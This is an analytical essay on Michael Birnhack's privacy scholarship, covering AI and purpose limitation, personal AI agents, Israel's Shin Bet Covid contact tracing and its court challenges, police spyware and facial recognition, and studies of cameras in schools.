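Birnhack and Solove disagree about control. As Birnhack reports it, Solove believes AI has doomed privacy-as-control because users can't understand how the technology affects them. Birnhack agrees this is a serious difficulty but replies that Solove, like other American critics, reduces control to consent. This reply is convincing on purpose limitation but less so on inference. Solove argues that when a company generates new data about people, the line between collecting and processing blurs, and the company can get around protections tied to collection.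 For example, a bank that can infer an illness from Tamar's spending doesn't need to ask about her health. Birnhack's analysis leaves the legal status of such inferences partly open, so on this point it supports Solove's lower grade.

### Hay and the case for looser rules

Dan Hay, an Israeli privacy lawyer and researcher at Reichman University, has the opposite complaint. In *The Fair Use of Personal Data* (2026), he argues that purpose limitation hinders AI development. Developers often can't say in advance what a deep-learning system will find, and asking thousands of people for new consent is expensive or impossible. The GDPR offers other grounds, such as a company's legitimate interests, but he thinks they leave developers too uncertain.

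He proposes borrowing the idea of fair use from copyright law. The Knesset would permit what he calls detached use, in which a developer trains a system to find general patterns that benefit society and the results are never applied to the people whose data trained it. This would apply even if the training breached purpose limitation. Hay would make companies prove that their use was detached, require strong security, and publish the names of those that abused the exception.

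The bank's training of the model might qualify for Hay's exception, but its scoring of Tamar would not. If one of the 200,000 borrowers came back for a second loan, though, the bank would be scoring someone whose record helped train the model. Hay says direct or indirect contact of this kind breaks the detachment. His exception might therefore suit a research hospital better than a lender with repeat customers.

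Hay and Birnhack disagree about anonymization. Birnhack imagines a woman who opposes abortion for religious reasons and has had a miscarriage. He asks whether she would agree to doctors using her anonymized records to improve techniques for inducing abortions. Hay answers that even she would want the best techniques if her health required an abortion, and that once her data are anonymous she can have no control over them. The first answer doesn't meet the objection, since she might benefit from the research and still want to be asked. The second assumes that anonymizing the data needs no permission, which Birnhack disputes.

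Amendment 13 now defines "use" as any operation on personal data. Taken literally, this includes removing names from the data, which supports Birnhack's position, but Hay maintains that a step that protects privacy falls outside the definition.

The underlying moral disagreement, as with medical research, is about whether using people's data without asking them is wrong in itself. Hay accepts that it may infringe their autonomy but thinks the benefit to society can justify it. There is also a factual disagreement about how much purpose limitation slows development. Hay points out that the United States produces more innovations than the EU, but this is weak evidence because the two differ in many ways besides privacy law.

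### Personalized legal rules

Birnhack had encountered a similar efficiency argument before. The legal scholars Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz proposed using big data to personalize default rules, the rules that apply when people haven't chosen something else. Inheritance law, for example, could give each person who dies without a will a default based on what similar people tend to want.

In his reply, *Personalized Privacy* (2020), Birnhack objected that they treated privacy as a nuisance that should give way to efficiency before anyone had examined either. They focused mainly on data collection and said little about later use. They seemed to assume a single profile of each person, open to every seller and perhaps to the state, which would break purpose limitation and make it hard for people to escape their classification. They also suggested using the profile to identify people who care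 about privacy, which, as Birnhack noted, means collecting data on people to learn that they don't want it collected.

Birnhack argued that it is often enough to ask customers what they want. In one example, a customer in a wheelchair needs a television delivered to his home. The shop doesn't have to know about his disability, because it can ask every customer whether to deliver the item or hold it at the store.

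He accepted personalization in one case, the fate of people's online accounts after they die. In an Israeli survey about social networks, 36 percent of users wanted nobody to have access to their accounts, 45 percent wanted to give full access, and 19 percent wanted to give partial access. Few users leave instructions, so any uniform default would go against many users' wishes. A company such as Facebook could predict each user's preference from data it already holds, without a central profile or any role for the state.

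Birnhack's dispute with Porat and Strahilevitz is therefore about when prediction may replace asking people, and who has to hold the data to make it, not about prediction itself. His exception assumes, for the sake of the example, that Facebook has obtained valid consent, which is generous given what he says elsewhere about privacy policies.

### What Israeli regulators have done

Israel has no general AI statute. According to a 2023 government policy paper, which the Privacy Protection Authority helped write, existing privacy law applies when developers collect personal data for AI. Birnhack notes that the paper lists much the same difficulties as he does, including consent, data minimization, purpose limitation and the inference of sensitive facts.

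The Authority went further in draft guidance that it published for comment in April 2025. It said that the privacy law covers both the training and the use of AI systems, and that scraping personal data requires informed consent. It also suggested that the right to correct data might sometimes extend to the algorithm that produced the error, which could help Tamar more than a right to correct her file. It is unconfirmed whether the Authority has issued a final version, and a court could read the law differently.

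A team of Israeli ministries and financial regulators studied AI in finance, with bank credit as one of its test cases. In its 2024 interim report, the team favored duties that increase with a system's risk over one rule for every use. The final report followed in December 2025.

Birnhack does not appear to have commented on the draft guidance or the finance report, or to have argued for or against a separate AI statute. He writes that the EU's AI Act deals with certain aspects of privacy but does not regulate it comprehensively. He also writes that early regulation can discourage useful inventions, while late regulation has to undo established practices at great cost.

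### Personal agents as a test

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for a user through her accounts, for example by reading her email, moving her appointments and paying her bills. Birnhack's article doesn't discuss such agents, and they fit his definition poorly because they mainly carry out tasks rather than apply a general pattern to a named person.

Birnhack predicts that as more people use AI, it will raise questions of classical privacy between individuals. An AI agent with access to an inbox seems to raise one of them. Its user may have agreed to let it read everything, but the friend who wrote to her about his divorce has not. Birnhack's closest example involves the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone uses AI to write a letter of recommendation and types in details about the candidate, which might then appear in another user's results.

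Purpose limitation also applies, though "do my errands" is almost as vague a purpose as "train the machine". Birnhack's 2020 objection to the single profile is more useful. A bank, a clinic and an email provider each hold data about part of a person's life, and purpose limitation helps keep those parts separate. An agent connected to all three combines the data for the company that runs it, at the user's own request. On his principles, that company should use the data only for the errands and let the user see and delete what it keeps.

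His framework offers less guidance on the agent's actions. If the agent accepts a shop's privacy policy while buying shoes, somebody has to decide whether the user has consented. If it sends her medical report to the wrong person, privacy law can treat this as a disclosure, but his stages don't show how to divide responsibility between her and the company. An agent could also strengthen a user's continuous control by sending access requests to all forty of her apps and reading the replies. She would then depend on the agent's provider to exercise her rights against everyone else, and possibly against the provider itself.

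## Limits on surveillance by the state and in schools

In a March 2020 Shomrim interview, *I am not sure whether the recent precedents can be undone*, Birnhack pointed out that people can't leave the state the way they can usually leave a company they distrust, even if leaving the company is inconvenient. The Israeli government had just begun using the Shin Bet's counterterrorism tools to trace people exposed to Covid. Haleva-Amir writes in *The Technological Tracking Strategy during Covid-19* that Israel was the only democracy to give its security service this job.

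### Tracing contacts by phone

Cahane (2021) explains in *Israel’s SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem* that a 2002 law lets the prime minister order phone and internet companies to give the Shin Bet metadata, meaning information about communications other than their content. In late March 2020 two Israeli journalists revealed that the Shin Bet had been storing this metadata for nearly two decades in a database known as "the Tool", which holds call records, phone locations and web browsing histories. The police need a judge's warrant to get metadata, while the Shin Bet needs only its director's permission to use what it has stored.

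When someone tested positive, the Health Ministry sent her details to the Shin Bet. The service worked out where her phone had been over the previous 14 days and who had been close to her. It then gave the ministry her route, the names and phone numbers of these people, and the time and place of each contact. The ministry told them to quarantine. The Shin Bet did not contact them or enforce the quarantine, and the ministry had no direct access to the Tool.

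The first request came on 9 March 2020. The State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, later found that the first two searches had no legal basis. The government then asked the Knesset's intelligence subcommittee to approve the tracking. Its members wanted a proper discussion, but the outgoing Knesset dissolved before they decided, so the government authorized the tracking through emergency regulations. On 19 March the Supreme Court ordered the Shin Bet to stop the tracking within days unless the new Knesset set up a committee to oversee it. The Knesset did so, and the new subcommittee approved the tracking for 30 days.

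In late April the Court ruled in *Ben Meir* that the government could continue the tracking only if the Knesset passed a law authorizing it. The existing statute let ministers and the subcommittee give the Shin Bet extra tasks for national security, and the case depended largely on how broadly to read that term. The judges also discussed privacy, but they didn't base their decision on it or decide whether the tracking was worth the harm.

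The Knesset passed the law in July 2020, during the second wave. According to Verfassungsblog (2021), the government could authorize tracking for up to 21 days at a time if it was necessary and there was no suitable alternative. The government first had to consider the effect on privacy, and a Knesset committee could shorten or reject each authorization. People sent into quarantine could appeal, and the Health Ministry had to offer the public a voluntary tracing technology. Ministers also had to receive the Privacy Protection Authority's opinion. By December the Authority had written seven opinions against the tracking, with no visible effect.

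Civil rights groups challenged the law, and in March 2021 a majority of seven Supreme Court justices placed major restrictions on the tracking. The New Israel Fund celebrates the ruling in *Victory Against Unlawful State Surveillance*, but it is not a neutral source because it funds three of the groups that brought the case.

### Whether the tracking worked

The case for using the Shin Bet was strongest at the beginning, when confirmed cases in Israel rose from about six to 178 within two weeks and there was no vaccine. Interviews with patients can identify people they know, such as dinner guests, but not strangers who sat near them on a bus. Location records can identify those strangers, and finding an infected one early may prevent further infections and deaths.

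The Comptroller's report of October 2020 contains the best public figures. For every 100 patients referred to it, the Shin Bet found about 28 more people who were infected. This supports the government's case, since some of them might otherwise have infected others. But only 3.5 percent of the contacts the Shin Bet identified were found to be infected, compared with nearly 24 percent of those found by ordinary interviews. At these rates, the Shin Bet would flag roughly 800 contacts for every 100 patients, and more than 770 of them would not be confirmed as infected.

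Not all of these 770 people were identified by mistake, since someone can sit next to a patient and stay healthy. Interviews are also likely to identify family members, who run a higher risk than strangers on a bus, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the Tool's inaccuracy. But there were real errors too. Some people complained that the ministry had quarantined them after they had only spoken to a patient by phone, and Cahane suggests that the Shin Bet's use of call records may explain this. More than 63 percent of appeals succeeded, but this isn't the error rate for everyone the service flagged, because people who knew they had been at home had the most reason to appeal.

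None of these figures shows how many lives the tracking saved. Estimating that would require knowing how many of the infected contacts interviewers would have found anyway, how many people those contacts would have infected, and how many of those people would have died. In the published part of the report, the Comptroller drew no direct conclusion about the Tool's effectiveness and recommended that ministers consider whether thorough interviews would be a better choice.

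### Birnhack's case for a civilian alternative

Birnhack also took part in these events, and his curriculum vitae lists his activities. In March 2020 he advised the Health Ministry on the privacy aspects of HaMagen ("the shield"), its contact tracing app. On 26 March he testified before the intelligence subcommittee, and on 20 April he testified before its parent committee about police enforcement of quarantine. That year he also co-founded Privacy Israel, an organization that joined a court challenge to the July law.

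In the Shomrim interview, Birnhack accepted that public health might outweigh privacy in the end. He objected to assuming so from the start, because weighing them against each other makes a government look for ways to limit the damage. He doubted that only the Shin Bet could do the job, and remarked that its name was the General Security Service, "not the General Health Service". He thought treating sick people as a security problem would teach citizens to obey the state out of fear instead of trust.

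He worried most about the precedent. In the next crisis, he predicted, officials would say that the country had used such measures before and the world hadn't ended. That claim would be hard to refute, because people rarely notice a loss of privacy the way they notice censorship. Events have only partly confirmed his prediction. The tracking came up again with the Omicron variant in December 2021, when he published a commentary on it, but that was the same disease. Using the Tool for an unrelated civilian problem would be much stronger evidence.

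In 2020, Birnhack and Mickey Zar, a legal scholar whose doctorate he had supervised, wrote 109 pages of privacy guidelines for designers of contact tracing technologies. On 15 July, five days before the Knesset passed the law, Birnhack and two co-authors called in *Haaretz* for a civilian replacement for the Shin Bet tracking. Civil society groups and privacy experts had drafted a bill along these lines. Cahane believes the bill influenced the section of the law that requires the Health Ministry to offer a voluntary tool.

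HaMagen used a phone's location data to check whether its owner had been near a known patient. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Privacy Doesn't Have to Die* contrasts the app, which had a public privacy policy, with the Shin Bet's tracking, about which the public knew little. Under the July law, people could also choose whether to install such technology.

The main difficulty for Birnhack's proposal is that the second version of HaMagen failed. A voluntary app can't trace people who don't install it, whereas the Shin Bet could track almost anyone with a phone. Supporters of the app can answer that the government never gave it a fair chance. The Comptroller urged ministries to promote civilian alternatives, and in November 2020 the Supreme Court demanded to know why the Health Ministry had not done so. But the Privacy Protection Authority had found no link in other countries between tracing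 technology, voluntary or compulsory, and the spread of the virus. That weakens the case for both the Shin Bet's tracking and an app to replace it.

### Constitutional limits and privacy engineering

Birnhack set out his approach in "Privacy in Crisis: Constitutional Engineering and Privacy Engineering", a 2022 article in Hebrew. He summarizes its aim in *Privacy in Crisis*, a short piece for Tel Aviv University alumni. He considers the choice between health and privacy too simple, even though privacy can look like a luxury when doctors are risking their lives. The state has to fight the disease and also ensure that people still have enough privacy when the crisis is over.

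In *Privacy in War* (2024), Birnhack describes privacy as a boundary that the state may cross only with sufficiently explicit legal authority, and only if its action is proper and proportionate. In the Covid case, this meant asking whether the Knesset had authorized the Shin Bet to trace patients and whether the benefit justified the intrusion.

Privacy engineering applies privacy by design to building a system for a public emergency. For example, engineers can decide whether an app collects a phone's whole route or only its encounters with other phones, who receives the results, and when the system deletes them.

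Law and system design each make up for weaknesses in the other. The rule giving the Health Ministry a patient's contacts but no raw metadata was a sensible design choice, but it left in place the underlying database, which already covered the whole population. Legal authority, meanwhile, doesn't make a tool accurate. Both also affect the test of proportionality, because a court can more easily reject an intrusive measure when engineers have built a less intrusive one that works. The failure of HaMagen, the less intrusive alternative, therefore mattered legally as well as medically.

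The constitutional half also depends on institutions willing to apply it. In March 2020 the chairman of the intelligence subcommittee, Gabi Ashkenazi, said that any extension would require detailed evidence that no alternative existed. At the end of April, shortly before becoming foreign minister, he approved an extension without that evidence. In November the privacy experts who regularly attended the hearings announced a boycott, complaining that members barely let them speak. Cahane concludes that Israel needs an independent commission with the power to veto surveillance. Such a commission could enforce the constitutional half without depending on the governing coalition.

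### How long an emergency lasts

Governments usually defend emergency surveillance by promising that it is temporary. Birnhack (2023) examines such claims in *The Temporal Dimension of Surveillance*. He argues that any surveillance system involves several timelines with different speeds, including those of events, technological capability, government and law. Officials and judges can make a system look more or less legitimate by choosing which timeline to emphasize. He tests the idea on three Supreme Court cases about the Covid tracking.

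*Ben Meir* illustrates the method. The virus was spreading by the day, and the government could issue regulations within days, but the Court took until late April to reach its decision. The Tool could immediately search the previous two weeks because the Shin Bet had been collecting everyone's data for years. The Court required a law, and allowed the subcommittee to extend the tracking for a few more weeks if the government started drafting one. A judge who focuses on the virus will see those weeks as a necessary stopgap, while one who focuses on the legal timeline will notice that tracking without a proper law had already gone on for more than a month.

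The 21-day limit in the July law raises the same issue. Each renewal looks short, and a committee that approved the last one has little reason to refuse the next. The Supreme Court restricted the tracking only after nearly eight months of authorizations under the law. Birnhack's method is good at exposing this kind of gradual extension, but it doesn't establish how long an emergency power should last.

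In *Privacy in War* he extends the point to the war that began in October 2023. He writes that calling a situation an emergency cuts the present off from the past and the future, and comes with a promise that suspended rights will return. His examples include politicians who had themselves photographed in front of destroyed homes, an intrusion that involved no surveillance system. He places a ruined house in a gray area between public and private, because it is open to view but still somebody's home.

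### Protesters, suspects and faces

Surveillance can also affect people who have done nothing wrong and are never investigated. In The Forward's *Israel employs controversial tracking tool to fight surging COVID*, a critic named Bar Sinai warned that getting used to constant tracking by a secret agency could discourage political activity. Birnhack discusses political protest in "Demonstrations as Surveillance", which the *Tel Aviv University Law Review* lists for 2026. Its Hebrew title calls the demonstration an "arena of surveillance".

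Birnhack's account of privacy as control gives a reason to protect people at a protest, even though they are in public. A demonstrator chooses to let passers-by see her face, but she hasn't agreed to let the police record her name and keep a list of every protest she attends. The outermost of his circles, which limits the power of the state, also applies, because the people in power may be the ones she is protesting against. The police can reply that they need to identify anyone who turns violent, but that would justify examining footage after an assault more easily than identifying everyone in the crowd.

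In January 2022, the press reported that Israeli police had used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO. Within days Birnhack published two articles, one telling the police in its title that privacy is not a luxury and the other on constitutional privacy in police investigations. In February he spoke at a conference on the need for a digital surveillance law.

Israeli law on police surveillance developed around tools narrower than spyware. Under a 1979 statute, the police need a warrant from a senior district judge to listen to conversations, and can get one only for serious offenses. A 2007 statute covers metadata. Birnhack testified in the Knesset on that bill, and the Supreme Court later read the statute narrowly, allowing only targeted collection. Unlike a wiretap, spyware can copy years of messages, photographs and notes already on a phone. Under Birnhack's test of explicit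 authority, a warrant to listen to future calls shouldn't be enough for that. The police can reasonably respond that encryption can keep a suspect's messages out of reach of an ordinary wiretap, but that is a reason to ask the Knesset for a new power, which it could then also limit.

In September 2023 Birnhack wrote in *Haaretz* about a law that, according to the headline, would turn Israelis into "citizens under surveillance". The law was very probably a government-backed bill to let the police put biometric cameras in public places. The newspaper *Calcalist* reported that month that the police would decide where to use the cameras, operate them and supervise themselves. Experts warned that people would lose the anonymity they normally have in the street, and feared that AI could use the images to infer people's moods or sexual orientation.

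The case for such cameras is that they can pick out a wanted person or a missing child in a crowd, which officers watching hundreds of screens can't reliably do. But to find one face, the system has to scan everybody who walks past. Birnhack, who would ban such cameras in advance, has long opposed government biometrics. In 2012 he wrote that Israel's national biometric database deserved "a donkey's burial", a biblical phrase for a burial without honor. A narrower law might allow searches for named suspects with a judge's approval, but the cameras would still be there if a later government wanted to use them more widely. It is unconfirmed whether the Knesset has passed the 2023 bill, or what rules govern police facial recognition in late 2026.

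### Cameras in schools

Birnhack and Lotem Perry-Hazan, an education scholar at the University of Haifa, published six articles on cameras in schools between 2016 and 2021. They studied primary and high school pupils as well as teachers. Shiran German, a master's student they jointly supervised, worked with them on the primary school research.

The first article places school surveillance "in the shadow of imagined law". Imagined law is what people believe the law to be, which can guide their decisions even when they are wrong. For instance, a head teacher might think that a sign at the gate makes any camera legal. She might use footage recorded to catch burglars to check when teachers arrive, without realizing that purpose limitation could forbid it.

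A 2018 article considers how school cameras affect what pupils learn about due process, privacy and trust. It describes the cameras as part of a "hidden human rights curriculum", meaning what pupils learn about rights from how a school treats them rather than from its lessons. For example, pupils may be taught in civics that people are innocent until proven guilty, but can conclude from a camera in the corridor that the school suspects them all.

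The article on primary schools discusses normalization, in which children come to see cameras as ordinary, and resistance to the cameras. If privacy is understood as control, a child who avoids a camera or complains about it is trying to keep some control, while one who has stopped noticing it may not realize there is anything to control. The cameras that help teachers supervise pupils also record the teachers at work. The 2021 article describes teachers' awareness of rights as "differential", or uneven.

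Interviews suit this research because they can show what people think the law requires and how they justify a camera to themselves, which a count of cameras would miss. They are less useful for estimating how many Israeli pupils object to cameras, especially if those who agree to talk have stronger opinions than the rest. Pupils may also tell a researcher that they don't mind being filmed and still behave differently in front of a camera. Finding out whether cameras reduce bullying or theft would require incident records from comparable schools with and without cameras.
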